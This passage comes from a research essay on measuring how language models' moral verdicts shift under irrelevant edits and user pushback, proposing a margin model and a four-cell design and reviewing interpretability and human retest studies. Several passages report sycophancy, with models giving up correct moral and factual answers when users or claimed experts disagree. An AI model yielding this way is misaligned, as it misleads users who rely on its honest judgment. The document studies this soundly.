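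Finally, a model can check a calculation by redoing it, but when it reconsiders a moral verdict, no procedure will reliably lead it back to the same answer. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) asked models a question, had a simulated user push back on the answer, and asked again. Some of the questions required the model to trace a short program by hand. Without pushback, 15% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's second replies contained visible calculation. With four of the six civil forms of pushback, 70–91% did, and most of those replies ended with the correct answer.

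### The margin model

A small mathematical model shows how much difficulty alone can matter. Suppose a language model favours its leading answer by a margin *m*, and an irrelevant edit adds a random amount to that margin. The random amounts average zero and have a standard deviation of *s*, so *s* measures how brittle the model is. The answer flips when the edit pushes the margin below zero. If the amounts follow a normal distribution,

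P(flip) = Φ(−m/s)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

With *s* = 1, a question with a margin of 2 flips 2.3% of the time and a question with a margin of 0.5 flips 30.9% of the time. The second rate is 13 times the first, even though the model is equally brittle on both questions. If moral questions tend to have smaller margins than arithmetic ones, their flip rates will be higher even if edits disturb both subjects equally.

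Taking the ratio of two flip rates doesn't solve the problem. Doubling *s* to 2 raises the first rate sevenfold, from 2.3% to 15.9%, but the second only from 30.9% to 40.1%. If the model is exactly undecided on a question, its answer flips half the time whatever the value of *s*. Experimenters who can read a model's probabilities can do better by recording how far each edit moves the balance between the two leading answers, whether or not the answer flips. The spread of those movements estimates *s* directly.

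The model's main prediction is well supported. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on 4,200 French questions from seven tasks, including mathematics and moral judgment, with apostrophes dropped, accents dropped or typing errors added. They sorted the questions each model had originally answered correctly into quarters by the gap in probability between its two leading answers. In every model, the quarter with the smallest gaps had the highest share of answers that turned wrong. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points even with the heavier edits, so the instability was concentrated in a small part of the test.

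Huang and Zhang found the same pattern with pushback. They ran each of 240 short moral cases 21 times to see how evenly a model's answers split. A user's mildly worded contrary opinion changed answers about 40 percentage points more often on the closely split cases than on those where all 21 runs agreed. But it still changed Claude Sonnet 5's answers to the unanimous cases by 17.5 points, and these cases were so numerous that they accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models that opinions moved most. Giving 21 identical answers is compatible with a probability of up to 13% for the other answer, so the model's preference may have been modest in some of these cases.

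Pushback also differs from a neutral edit because it pushes in a known direction. In the formula, a push of size *d* against the leading answer reduces the margin from *m* to *m* − *d*. A push of 1.5 therefore gives a question with a margin of 2 the same 30.9% flip rate as an unpushed question with a margin of 0.5. So if an edit accidentally hints at an answer more strongly in one subject than in the other, that subject will look more brittle.

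Measuring margins by repeated runs requires care with the temperature, because a lower temperature makes the verdicts agree more often. If a model favours one verdict by 90 to 10 at a temperature of 1, it will give the other verdict only 0.4% of the time at 0.4. Fifteen runs at 0.4 would then all agree about 94% of the time, making the case look completely decided, compared with about 21% of the time at 1. This may partly explain why the correlation between a model's variation across reruns and its flip rate in the Reddit study ranged from 0.71 down to 0.37.

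### Why controlling for the margin can hide the effect

Comparing moral and non-moral questions that have equal margins, or controlling for the margin in a regression, would remove the effect that the experiment is looking for if conflicting moral sources cause flips by shrinking the margin. In the earlier example of the man who read his sister's messages, rights-based text gave "wrong" a probability of 0.9 and consequence-based text gave it 0.2. Either source alone would have produced a fairly firm verdict. Mixed in equal parts, they give 0.55, a margin so small that almost any edit could tip the verdict.

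Suppose that moral questions have a margin of 0.5 and arithmetic questions a margin of 2, with *s* = 1 for both. The flip rates are then 30.9% and 2.3%, and controlling for the margin removes the whole difference. It would be right to conclude that moral conflict plays no part if the moral margins were small because the stories left out important facts. But if they were small because moral sources conflict, that conflict would account for all 28.6 points of the difference. The verdicts and margins are the same in both cases, so no statistical adjustment of these data can tell them apart.

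Part of the effect should remain after the control. In the mixture formula, an edit that shifts weight from one source to another moves the verdict further when the sources disagree more, so for such edits conflict should increase *s* as well as reduce *m*. But an increase in *s* is hard to see on the closest questions. Doubling *s* from 1 to 2 adds only 9 points to the flip rate at a margin of 0.5, compared with a maximum of about 16 points at a margin near 1.4. An experiment that uses only the hardest dilemmas is therefore poorly suited to detecting extra sensitivity on moral questions, and it should also include some on which the model leans moderately one way.

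Matching also fails if the same measured margin means different things in different subjects. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) put 1,000 factual and 2,000 moral questions into the same two-option format, then told nine models that experts or most people favoured a particular answer. When the strongest of these messages favoured the wrong answer, the models gave up 37.1% of their correct moral answers and 31.8% of their correct factual ones. To check whether lower confidence explained the gap, they looked only at answers to which a model had given a probability above 0.9. The gap grew, to 41.2% for moral answers and 19.3% for factual ones.

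These probabilities were available for only seven of the models. Averaged over those seven, the reversal rates for all correct answers were about 44% on moral questions and 39% on factual ones. Compared with these rates, high-confidence answers were reversed half as often on factual questions but almost as often on moral ones. At face value, the margin can't explain this difference between moral and factual questions.

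However, the models had chosen the benchmark's moral answer only 50.3% of the time before any pressure, about what guessing would achieve, and GPT-4o had chosen it 48.6% of the time. Many of the benchmark's cases have an answer that most people would accept, so something about the format or the labels probably kept the models from judging the cases properly. A probability of 0.9 may therefore have reflected a preference for the letter A or B rather than confidence in a moral verdict. Kim and Flanigan also used agreement between models as a measure of whether a question was settled. They compared questions on which at least seven of the nine models had originally agreed, and a similar gap remained, at 34.3% against 28.2%. But a shared preference for a letter could also produce this agreement.

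A better comparison uses questions whose margins are small for a known reason, such as Huang and Zhang's arithmetic task. A program updates two counters over a number of rounds, and the model has to say whether one counter ends above or below a threshold. They ran the model many times to measure the spread of its answers, then set the threshold relative to that spread. A threshold in the middle leaves the model nearly undecided, even though there are no conflicting sources about the answer. If the model's answers flip more often on moral dilemmas with the same measured margin, something other than closeness must be responsible. Such arithmetic questions are becoming hard to write for the best models, and two of the models they tested were too accurate for the task.

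### A design with four cells

Experimenters don't have to match margins question by question if they vary the subject and the amount of disagreement separately. To do this, they need both contested and settled questions in each subject, moral and factual.

| | Contested | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| **Moral** | May a doctor help a dying patient to end her life? | May someone rob a stranger for fun? |
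| **Factual** | Did disease or climate do more to weaken the Roman Empire? | Did Rome fall before the French Revolution? |

The design compares how much disagreement raises the flip rate on moral questions with how much it raises the rate on factual ones. If the increase is larger for moral questions, the difference is the moral excess, the extra inconsistency that remains after fair matching. Statisticians call this kind of difference an interaction.

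Two invented sets of flip rates show how the calculation works:

| | Moral, contested | Moral, settled | Factual, contested | Factual, settled | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data set A | 24% | 6% | 22% | 5% | 1 point |
| Data set B | 24% | 6% | 12% | 5% | 11 points |

In data set A, disagreement adds 18 points to the moral flip rate and 17 points to the factual one, so the interaction is 1 point. In data set B, it adds 18 points to the moral rate but only 7 to the factual rate, so the interaction is 11 points. Comparing moral dilemmas with simple facts would give a difference of 19 points in both data sets. Contested factual questions are needed to determine that almost all of this difference comes from disagreement in data set A, while more than half is specific to morality in data set B.

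Because flip rates respond unevenly to changes in *m* and *s*, the interaction should also be checked on the scale of the margin model. Converted to *m*/*s*, the flip rates for moral questions give 0.71 with disagreement and 1.55 without it. The corresponding values for factual questions are 0.77 and 1.64 in data set A, and 1.18 and 1.64 in data set B. Disagreement therefore lowers the ratio by about 0.85 for moral questions, compared with about 0.87 for factual questions in data set A and 0.47 in data set B. The small excess for moral questions disappears in the comparison with data set A but remains in the comparison with data set B. Determining whether the remaining excess comes from smaller margins or greater sensitivity requires measuring the margins as well.

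The comparison should also include aesthetic questions, such as which of two films is better, because they involve contested values but usually no moral stakes. Queloz's argument about missing mutual support applies to evaluative questions in general, so experimenters who compare only moral and factual questions could mistake an effect of evaluation for an effect of morality. Arithmetic questions provide a reference point where the answer is certain and sources don't disagree, and experimenters can vary their difficulty with the threshold method.

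Researchers need evidence from outside the model to decide which questions are contested, such as surveys, votes by the Reddit forum's commenters, or a count of the positions taken in a sample of documents. If they classify a question as contested because the model wavers on it, they have selected on the margin again. Expert opinion is a poor guide to disagreement in the training text, because experts can all reject a misconception that is common in that text.

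*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), a study of how models persuade one another in debates, provides a partial template. Its newly written questions include moral trade-offs with defensible arguments on both sides, moral cases with one intended answer, true-or-false questions about common misconceptions, and public policy questions. The first two types fit the moral cells. The policy questions would be a poor choice for the contested factual cell because they were deliberately written so that no factual answer could resolve them.

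Finding contested facts that are free of moral content is probably the hardest part of the design. *ConsistencyAI* (2025), which compared the facts that models gave to users from different demographic groups, found less consistency on politically contested topics, such as immigration and crime, and on topics with many sources and rapid change, such as housing costs. This supports including contested facts as a comparison. But people argue about immigration and crime largely because of their values, so a model could draw on moral text when answering. Disputes about the causes of ancient migrations or the authorship of old plays would involve less moral content, but models have seen much less text about them, which could also change the margins.

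### Matching the format and the edits

Controls that look reasonable can still make a model seem to have machinery devoted to morality when the evidence doesn't show it. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) measured how strongly a model's attention heads affected its answers. The effect on moral questions was 2.25 times the effect on an earlier set of controls, which asked how good a thing or situation was, such as the weather in Paris in summer and in winter. Those controls also used different sentence frames and answer words from the moral questions. Compared with non-moral normative questions that shared the frame and answer words, the moral effect was only 1.03 times as large. Moral content therefore did not produce the original gap, but the experiment could not separate the effects of frame, answer words and other differences in content.

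The same study warns that if researchers pick components because they respond strongly to moral questions, those components may show a stronger moral effect through selection alone. Similarly, if experimenters try many edits on moral dilemmas, keep the most disruptive ones and then apply them to arithmetic, they bias the comparison towards finding a larger effect on moral questions. They should choose the edits before seeing any results, or choose them on one set of questions and test them on another.

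Every cell also needs the same number of answer options, because many measures of instability depend on it. One useful measure comes from Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, who rephrased each task instruction 30 ways and calculated how widely a model's answers spread over the available categories:

S = −Σ p(answer) ln p(answer) / ln C

Here *p*(answer) is the share of rephrasings that produce a given answer, the sum runs over all the answers, and *C* is the number of options. *S* is 0 when every rephrasing gives the same answer and 1 when the answers are spread evenly over all the options. *S* requires no answer key, so it works for films and moral dilemmas as well as for sums. But a model that splits evenly between two answers scores 1 on a two-option question and only 0.43 on a five-option question, although its answers vary just as much. Comparing five-option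 moral questions with two-option factual questions would therefore make the moral verdicts look too stable.

When a question offers two options, models may favour a letter, a position or the word "no", and pressure can strengthen that preference. Huang and Zhang asked both whether an action was wrong and whether it was acceptable, and measured how far the share of "yes" answers departed from that of a consistent model. When a user confidently asserted the opposite view, Claude Sonnet 4.6 shifted towards "no" by 26 points. Averaging over the two phrasings cancels such a shift only if the answers to both can move, and a phrasing that already gets "no" every time leaves no room for a further shift. Experimenters should therefore reverse the order and polarity of the options and use at least one other format, such as a free reply that ends in a fixed verdict line.

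Models should also have the same opportunity to reason about moral and non-moral questions. A study could test every condition twice, once with an immediate answer and once with reasoning first. If reasoning makes answers to arithmetic questions more consistent but leaves answers to moral dilemmas inconsistent, researchers will know that part of the gap in consistency comes from the chance to check one's work.

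Yu and colleagues come close to this ideal. They applied the same three types of edit to all seven tasks, leaving numbers and task markers unchanged, and made a lightly and a heavily edited version of each question. They scored every task by the probabilities of its listed answers. However, the tasks differ in the number of options, from two for moral judgment to five for review ratings, and the study didn't vary subject and disagreement independently.

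Typing errors are easy to match across subjects, but paraphrases are harder. Software can often confirm that a rewritten equation is equivalent to the original, but only people can judge whether a rewritten description of a quarrel keeps everything that matters. The automatic check that Thomas and Thomas used on theorems relies on agreement between models, so it can't establish whether a paraphrase of a moral case is faithful. If most models reverse their verdict, the paraphrase may have changed a relevant fact, or the models may all have learned from the same conflicting sources. Deleting every such case could therefore remove the evidence for the fragmentation hypothesis. A safer check is to show both versions to people who haven't seen the models' answers and ask whether anything relevant has changed.

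### Which changes should leave a verdict alone

A changed answer counts against a model only if the answer should have stayed the same. This is easy to decide for a sum but harder for a moral question, because moral philosophers disagree about how much consistency to expect of anyone. *Inconsistency in Ethics* (2020) accepts that consistent beliefs promote clarity and responsibility but argues that inconsistency can also be productive in moral life.

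Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply a similar view to language models. They distinguish six notions of moral consistency and argue that inconsistency of each kind is sometimes justified and even desirable. They treat consistency as a norm that a model may depart from if a recognisable moral or contextual reason justifies the departure and the model makes that reason transparent. They criticise benchmarks that treat every inconsistency as a fault.

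Before running the experiment, researchers can test each perturbation by asking whether anyone could sensibly offer it as a reason for a different verdict. Nobody could defend a new verdict because option B now comes before option A, a word has lost its accent, or the instructions have moved to the system message, so verdict changes after these edits belong in the flip rate. The same goes for asking whether a model approves of an act and then whether it opposes it, since answering "no" to both can be reasonable only for someone who is neutral.

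The sentence added to the tea story is different because it could be a reason to judge the narrator a little more harshly. Stenseke and colleagues' rule might allow a changed verdict if the model gave that reason. Claude and DeepSeek instead criticised conduct that the original post had already described, so their flips are hard to excuse. Researchers should still report edits like this separately from irrelevant ones.

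Retelling a story in the third person lies between these cases. The facts stay the same, but a careful judge might trust a first-person account less because it comes from an interested party. Researchers could replace "I" with "Sam" and state in both versions that an independent witness has confirmed the account. If verdicts still flipped, differences in trust would no longer justify the change.

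Some variations that look like perturbations are clearly relevant to the verdict. *Who Convinced Whom?* changes its scenarios by multiplying quantities by ten, involving the decision maker personally, adding public scrutiny or allowing the decision to be revisited after a year. A reasonable person might well change a verdict when ten times as much is at stake. These variations are useful for studying how context affects verdicts, but they shouldn't count towards a flip rate.

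A relevant change to the prompt can still expose a contradiction. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) translated models' answers into formal logic to look for claims that can't both be true. In one example, a model called equitable distribution a strict obligation, but after the prompt emphasised the benefits of favouring busy branches, it said that favouring them could be justified. It was reasonable for the model to respond to the benefits, but doing so contradicted its first answer, which had left no room for exceptions. A flip rate would record only the change of verdict, so it can miss the actual error, in this case an overconfident first answer.

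A person who thinks both choices in a dilemma are defensible may choose differently on different days without contradicting any belief. Similarly, if a model must answer "wrong" or "permissible", a stable view that the case is close can look like instability. Experimenters can add the option "too close to call" in every cell, including the factual ones, where it would mean that the evidence doesn't settle the question. They also have to report how often models choose it, because a model that always chose it would have a flip rate of zero.

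### Runs, models and sample size

An experiment should run both the original and the edited prompt several times. If the original prompt is run only once, the model may happen to give an answer it rarely gives, and a later return to its usual answer would be counted as a flip. Huang and Zhang showed how large this effect can be by replacing a model's usual answer in the transcript with one of its own minority answers. Nine of ten models returned to their usual answer 33 to 77 percentage points more often when the user offered a mildly worded opinion than when the user offered none, and almost any other remark had about the same effect.

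Repeated runs can also separate systematic failures from chance ones. Thomas and Thomas ran each theorem eight times at a temperature of 0.7 and called a failure systematic if the model was right in at most a quarter of the runs. For Claude Haiku 4.5, some rewording caused a systematic failure on 35.4% of the theorems it knew, compared with 37.5% when they counted failures of any kind. Nearly all of its flips were therefore reproducible. The same procedure would show whether moral flips are equally reproducible or mostly noise.

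Results from one model or one edit may not generalise. In Huang and Zhang's comparison, how much a model moved when a user stated a contrary opinion was almost unrelated to how much it moved when a user merely challenged the answer. The difference between moral and arithmetic questions also varied by model. On closely split questions, an opinion moved GPT-5 mini about 61 points more on moral cases than on arithmetic, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gave way on almost all of the arithmetic. A study that tested only one of these models could have concluded that moral answers are especially unstable or that they are not, depending on the model.

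A regression can combine the runs. Each row of data records whether one new answer differs from the model's usual answer to the original prompt:

Φ⁻¹(P(change)) = a + b·moral + c·edited + d·(moral × edited)

The variable "edited" is 0 for a rerun of the original prompt and 1 for an edited prompt, so *a* and *b* account for the ordinary noise in each subject. The domain-by-perturbation term, *d*, estimates how much more inconsistency an edit adds on moral questions than on others. It needs a separate value for each type of edit, because models differ in which edits affect them most.

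Unequal margins can still distort *d*. It can even be negative when a model is equally brittle on both subjects, because on this scale an edit adds less variation to answers that already vary between reruns. The full regression therefore also includes whether a question is contested, and all the interactions of that variable with the others. The coefficient on moral × contested × edited then corresponds to the interaction in the four-cell table, with rerun noise taken into account. The regression should also allow for differences between individual questions and models, since repeated answers to the same dilemma are not independent evidence.

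Interactions require large samples because they combine the uncertainty of all four cells. With the rates in data set B and 100 questions per cell, the 11-point interaction would have a 95% margin of error of about 12 points, so it could easily be chance. About 250 questions per cell would give an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a 5-point interaction would take roughly 1,400 questions per cell, and detecting a 1-point interaction, as in data set A, would take about 36,000. The control group in the experiment with the cat and the porcelain cup had only ten questions. With ten per cell, the margin of error would be nearly 40 points.

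These figures assume one edit per question. Adding edits takes less work than writing new questions, but each extra edit adds less information than a new question would, because failures cluster on particular questions. If the results of different edits to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, five edits provide only as much information as 1.7 independent questions.

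## What comparisons across kinds of judgment have found

No published study appears to have compared contested and settled questions on both moral and factual subjects. Kim and Flanigan compared moral questions with factual ones, and Huang and Zhang compared moral questions with arithmetic, but both studies used a message to push the model towards a different answer. The other, less direct comparisons come from rerunning identical prompts, looking inside models for parts that deal only with morality, and asking people the same moral questions more than once.

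### Mathematics and emojis

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each question five times, with identical wording and a temperature of 0.2. Some questions tested mathematical reasoning, and the others, from the tweet benchmark TweetEval, involved matching an emoji to a tweet. Both models were highly consistent in mathematics. On the emoji task, the five answers differed for more than half of the questions.

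Choosing between a sun and a heart emoji to end a tweet about the beach is not a moral question, so conflict between moral sources can't explain this gap.

The emoji questions were also much harder, so the experiment doesn't show that subjectivity causes the instability. Zhang and colleagues calculated each model's consistency, meaning the share of the five runs that gave its most common answer, and subtracted its accuracy. On the emoji task the average difference was 0.39 for GPT-4o and 0.53 for DeepSeek-V3. Consistency can't exceed 1, so GPT-4o was right at most 61% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 at most 47%. The researchers treat consistent errors as a kind of hallucination. That seems harsh, because the only answer counted as correct is the emoji the tweet's author used, and a sensible answer can easily differ from it. The task is more like guessing a fact about a stranger than judging whether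 a film is good.

The models also probably favored one answer only slightly on these questions. If a model gives one answer 87% of the time and another 13% of the time, five runs will include both answers in about half of cases. At a temperature of 0.2, an 87–13 split comes from underlying probabilities of only about 59% and 41%. When a model's preference is this weak, its answers should be unstable whatever the subject.

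The experiment included no moral questions, but the reruns by van Nuenen and Sachdeva allow a rough comparison because both studies tested DeepSeek V3. The model's verdicts differed across three runs on 13.4% of unaltered Reddit posts. Five runs would have raised this to about 22% at most, still less than half the rate on the emoji task, even though the Reddit study used a higher temperature. The Reddit study had only five possible answers, compared with 20 on the emoji task, which made agreement more likely. Still, the comparison doesn't suggest that moral verdicts are noisier than other subjective answers. Neither figure measures how much more the answers would vary if the questions were reworded.

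Most of the study by Zhang and colleagues is about values. They gave survey-style questions to 106 models and scored the answers on ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including power, tradition and benevolence. They scored about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey on the same scales. The models' answers clustered tightly, and 11 of 21 representative models varied less than the population of the least varied country. This counts slightly against the fragmentation hypothesis, since a model that drew about equally on rival traditions might be expected to vary at least as much as the people of one country. But the scores measure how much weight a model gives each value in general, while a verdict on a dilemma depends on which value the model puts first when two conflict, so a model could have very steady scores and still contradict itself on whether a kind lie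 is wrong.

### Judging morals and manners with the same parts

Comparing answers can't show whether moral verdicts depend on special parts of a model. If they do, those parts could be unstable while the rest of the model is stable. If a model uses the same parts to judge a theft and a rude remark, anything that disturbs those parts should affect both verdicts.

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) tested this in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. Their small pilot had found almost equal effects for moral and other norms once the format matched. For the main experiment, they wrote pairs of short phrases that differ by a word or two, with one version better than the other. Five annotators rated 242 pairs without knowing which kind of norm each was meant to represent, and 227 pairs met the researchers' standard for agreement.

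| Kind of pair | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | Comforting / mocking a crying child at the playground |
| Prudential (one's own interests) | 37 | Inspecting / forgetting the tent before the first camping trip |
| Etiquette | 22 | Greeting / avoiding the host when you arrive at a party |
| Aesthetic | 24 | Trimming / hacking the hedges in front of a historic mansion |
| Epistemic (quality of evidence) | 24 | Verifying / trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |
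| Descriptive (no norm involved) | 40 | The harvest after a season of steady rain / severe drought |

The annotators rated the pairs for moral content on a scale from 0 to 3. The moral pairs averaged 2.8, and the prudential, etiquette, aesthetic and epistemic pairs averaged 0.2.

The researchers gave 14 open models each phrase followed by either "is morally" or "is", and looked at the probabilities of the next word. A phrase's score is the total probability of 14 favourable words, such as "right" and "acceptable", minus that of 14 unfavourable ones. A model's preference is the difference between its scores for the better and worse versions.

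They then looked for the attention heads that produce this preference. They ran a model on the phrase about mocking the child, but replaced one head's output with the same head's output for the phrase about comforting the child. If the model's answer became more favourable, that head carried some of the information behind the judgment. They repeated this for every head and divided the size of each effect by the total for all heads. For example, if one head changes the score by 0.05 and all the effects add up to 0.50, that head's share is 10%.

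Using shares rather than raw effects avoids a misleading result. Comparing raw effects with those for the earlier controls, which were about things such as the weather, would have made 442 of the 512 attention heads in the smallest Llama model look specialized for moral judgment.

In each model, Liga and colleagues had picked out the ten heads that looked most moral on a separate set of 73 moral pairs. If these heads were specialised for morality, they should have accounted for a larger share of the effect on new moral pairs than on pairs about other norms. With the word "morally" in the prompt, the ratio of the first share to the second was 1.00 (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, it was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), so the heads contributed slightly more to judgments about other norms. Both intervals fall within the range of 0.8 to 1.25 that the researchers had decided in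 advance to treat as no meaningful difference. The way they chose the heads should, if anything, have pushed the ratio above 1, which makes the result more convincing.

The heads contributed four to five times as much to the verdicts as ten heads chosen at random. Replacing their output with its average reduced the typical model's preference by 23% on moral pairs and 28% on pairs about other norms when the prompt contained "morally", and by 18% and 21% when it didn't. On 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, an established moral benchmark, disabling the heads removed 37–39% of the models' distinction between acceptable and unacceptable conduct, while disabling random heads removed 1–3%.

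These heads may not even be specialised for judging conduct. Liga and colleagues also wrote pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the word "morally", the ten heads carried the same share for these pairs as for the pairs about norms.

The models could nevertheless distinguish moral matters from other kinds. Given a phrase followed by "is a matter of", they favoured the same category as the annotators for 81–92% of the prompts. In eight smaller models, the researchers removed or replaced the direction in internal activity that corresponded to moral words. This weakened the preference on moral pairs by 2–11% in seven of the models, and affected other pairs less or not at all. The models therefore distinguish moral questions from others, but this has only a small effect on which version they prefer.

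This gives some support to the general brittleness explanation. If a change of layout disturbs a general mechanism for telling good from bad, verdicts on manners and prudence should become unstable along with moral ones. But Liga and colleagues didn't measure flip rates, so we don't yet know whether the verdicts flip together.

### How conflict could enter shared machinery

The phrase pairs were deliberately clear-cut. The annotators agreed almost perfectly on which version was better, and no moral tradition is likely to favour mocking a crying child. In the mixture formula, shifting weight between two sources has almost no effect on the output when the sources agree. A model that had learned conflicting moral traditions could therefore have produced the same results, because none of the phrase pairs involved anything on which those traditions conflict.

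The shared heads could still receive conflicting inputs on contested questions. In the case of the man who read his sister's messages to protect her savings, the same heads that turn politeness into "good" for a party guest might turn the sister's right to privacy into "wrong" and the money she kept into "permissible". If the prompt changed how strongly the model registered each consideration, the verdict could flip while the heads worked normally.

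Liga and colleagues found that when the signals entering the ten heads all pointed the same way, they came from roughly the same parts of the prompt for moral pairs as for other norms. A simple classifier given the heads' output was right 83% of the time about which of the five standards applied, compared with 20% for guessing. The shared heads therefore don't remove the information that distinguishes kinds of standards, although the difference between morality and etiquette is much coarser than the difference between Kant and Aquinas.

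The result may not carry over to the format of many experiments on moral instability. When models had to choose between options labelled A and B, only six or seven of the 14 lost more of their preference from disabling the ten heads than from disabling any of 20 random sets. Oh and Demberg's dilemmas about self-driving cars used options labelled this way. The models were also small, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and the researchers gave even the assistant models plain text to complete instead of a conversation. The ten heads account for only a fifth to a quarter of the preference, so something more specifically moral could exist elsewhere in the network.

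Besides attention heads, Liga and colleagues examined features, which are patterns of internal activity that another algorithm had extracted from the models. The features that looked moral mostly responded to the word "morally". They were nearly as active for "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as for a real moral question, and barely active for a real moral question without the word. Features could therefore mislead anyone trying to observe a model switching between moral sources. One that becomes active when a prompt mentions duty or sin may also be responding to the vocabulary, without the model drawing on any tradition to reach its verdict.

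### What moral concepts have in common

Reblitz-Richardson's probing study at first seems to suggest the opposite. Its six moral directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26 (an angle of about 75 degrees), while six non-moral directions constructed in the same way averaged 0.013 (about 89 degrees). Moral concepts therefore share a component that was nearly absent from the non-moral set.

The two studies are compatible because they used different comparisons. The non-moral concepts were sentiment, register (such as formal or informal style), grammaticality, tense, number and topic. There is little reason to expect past tense and formal style to have much in common. The set did not include prudence, manners or craftsmanship, which are more likely to overlap with morality because they also involve judging what someone does. The component that the moral concepts share could therefore be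 a general sense that conduct is good or bad, which is roughly what the shared heads seem to process.

The overlap could also reflect emotion, because sentences about betrayal or cruelty are more emotionally charged than the neutral sentences Reblitz-Richardson paired with them. One of the non-moral directions was for sentiment, but a single direction can't show whether several emotional concepts would overlap. Reblitz-Richardson says the study lacks a control set of emotionally charged but non-moral sentences.

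The size of the overlap also depends on how researchers construct the directions. When Reblitz-Richardson compared every non-moral concept with the same pool of neutral sentences, instead of with its own matched sentences, the average similarity among the non-moral concepts rose to 0.53, about twice the moral figure. Matched sentences avoid this distortion, so the contrast between 0.26 for moral concepts and 0.013 for non-moral ones is probably real. But the non-moral concepts were drawn from grammar and style, and the difference between morality and other norms could be much smaller.

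The studies also measured different things. Probes show what information a network contains, while copying the output of attention heads shows what changes its answer. A model can represent moral concepts as related and still use general mechanisms to decide whether an act is acceptable. Liga and colleagues found both patterns in the same models and regard their results as compatible with Reblitz-Richardson's.

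The probing study includes moral conflict, which the phrase pairs lack. Reblitz-Richardson used 300 short dilemmas that each set two moral categories against each other. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours of agony, so care conflicts with authority. For each type of dilemma, a probe found the direction that distinguished these stories from neutral text. The two categories in conflict accounted for about 12% of that direction on average, compared with about 4% for categories that were not involved. The two contributed nearly equally, so the conflict had not clearly been resolved in favor of either one at that point in the network.

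The fragmentation hypothesis requires this inside a model, but the study had no non-moral conflicts for comparison. A model might also represent both considerations equally when choosing between a cheap flight and a short one, or between a witty film and a suspenseful one. Most of the dilemma direction was also unrelated to the moral categories. Part of this unrelated portion came from differences in writing style, because the dilemmas were brief stories and the sentences used to find the categories were plain statements.

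### People who answer twice

A model's noise floor is easier to interpret alongside the corresponding figure for people. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which killing one person would save five others. Participants rated each act from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not"), then rated it again six to eight days later. The researchers changed the characters' names between sessions to make the stories harder to recognise.

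On average, 49% of the ratings changed and 14% crossed the midpoint. These reversals were often large, averaging 3.56 points on a scale that spans six. More than half of the participants reversed at least one of their six judgments.

Few of these changes seem to have come from further thought. A considered change of mind should usually last, but people who had already changed a rating were more likely to change it again in a third session. Only about 17% of the changed ratings came from participants who said they had changed their minds after thinking about the stories or discussing them. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest that mood, tiredness or other circumstances could explain some of the rest, and that some may be measurement error.

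A follower of MacIntyre might expect unexplained reversals from people who lack a shared standard even for arguing with themselves, but people who are bad at repeating any difficult judgment would likely show them too. This study didn't ask the same people equally difficult non-moral questions, so it can't separate the two explanations.

People answer moral questions much less consistently when the case is controversial. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) reports experiments in which people repeatedly chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, over ten sessions in two weeks. About 99% of answers stayed the same when the choice was uncontroversial, but people changed their answers 10–18% of the time when it was controversial. They changed more often on choices they found difficult or answered slowly. Language models' verdicts similarly change most when the margin is small.

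The models' noise floors in the Reddit study, about 4–13%, are similar to the human figures, but the two are hard to compare directly because the Reddit posts included many easy cases and the models had more verdicts to choose from. People also remember earlier answers and live through a week between sessions, while a model starts each run with the same prompt and no memory of the last one. The human figures therefore suggest that the models' noise is less unusual than it might seem, but they don't show that it has the same cause as human inconsistency.

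Psychologists who have measured how stable scores on moral questionnaires are usually report correlations, which are hard to convert into flip rates. In the study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, the correlation between sessions was 0.61 for ratings of a dilemma about transplanting organs and 0.74 for ratings of one about a baby. Yet people reversed their judgments less often on the transplant dilemma (8%) than on the baby dilemma (12%). A correlation measures how well people keep their positions relative to one another, so a few changes can lower it a great deal if nearly everyone gives similar ratings.

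The same difficulty affects what may be the closest human comparison between moral and non-moral attitudes. *Moralized Rationality* is about people who consider it a moral matter to base beliefs on logic and evidence. The researchers retested about 200 participants after two or four months. Scores on the moral scale correlated at 0.77 with the earlier scores. The correlation was 0.79 on a companion scale, which measures how important people consider rationality without treating it as a moral obligation. These results don't suggest that moral attitudes are less stable. But each score combines answers to several general statements, which averages out much of the wavering on individual questions, and none of the statements involves judging a specific case.

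People seem to expect more consistency from moral judgments than from tastes. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that nobody criticises a diner who orders pasta one day and pizza the next, but someone who condemned capital punishment one day and approved of it the next would need a reason. They cite experiments in which people saw leaders who abandoned a moral stance as hypocritical. This expectation could make a language model's moral reversals more noticeable than its other reversals, even if they are no more common.

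The expectation has limits, because people can have good reasons to change a moral view. *Moral Change or Noise?*, another study of kidney allocation, separates legitimate changes in moral reasoning from changes caused by inattention, cognitive bias and other arbitrary factors. Retest rates for people reflect both kinds of change. When a model's answer changes between runs of an identical prompt, the change is always arbitrary, because nothing has happened between the runs that could give the model a reason to change its answer.

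### The cells that remain empty

Oh and Demberg found that Llama 3.1 70B answered much more consistently across prompt layouts when a car could spare everyone than when it had to kill someone. This gives a rough estimate, for one old model, of how much disagreement affects consistency on moral questions. Nobody appears to have tested contested and settled factual questions in the same layouts, which would show whether disagreement matters as much for factual questions.

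Faghih and colleagues have probably come closest to testing contested factual questions, because they paraphrased questions about popular misconceptions, about which ordinary text is often wrong. But the benchmark they used has been public for years, so developers may have trained models on its answers, and the study included no moral questions. No one has yet used neutral edits to test questions about contested history, such as the causes of Rome's decline.

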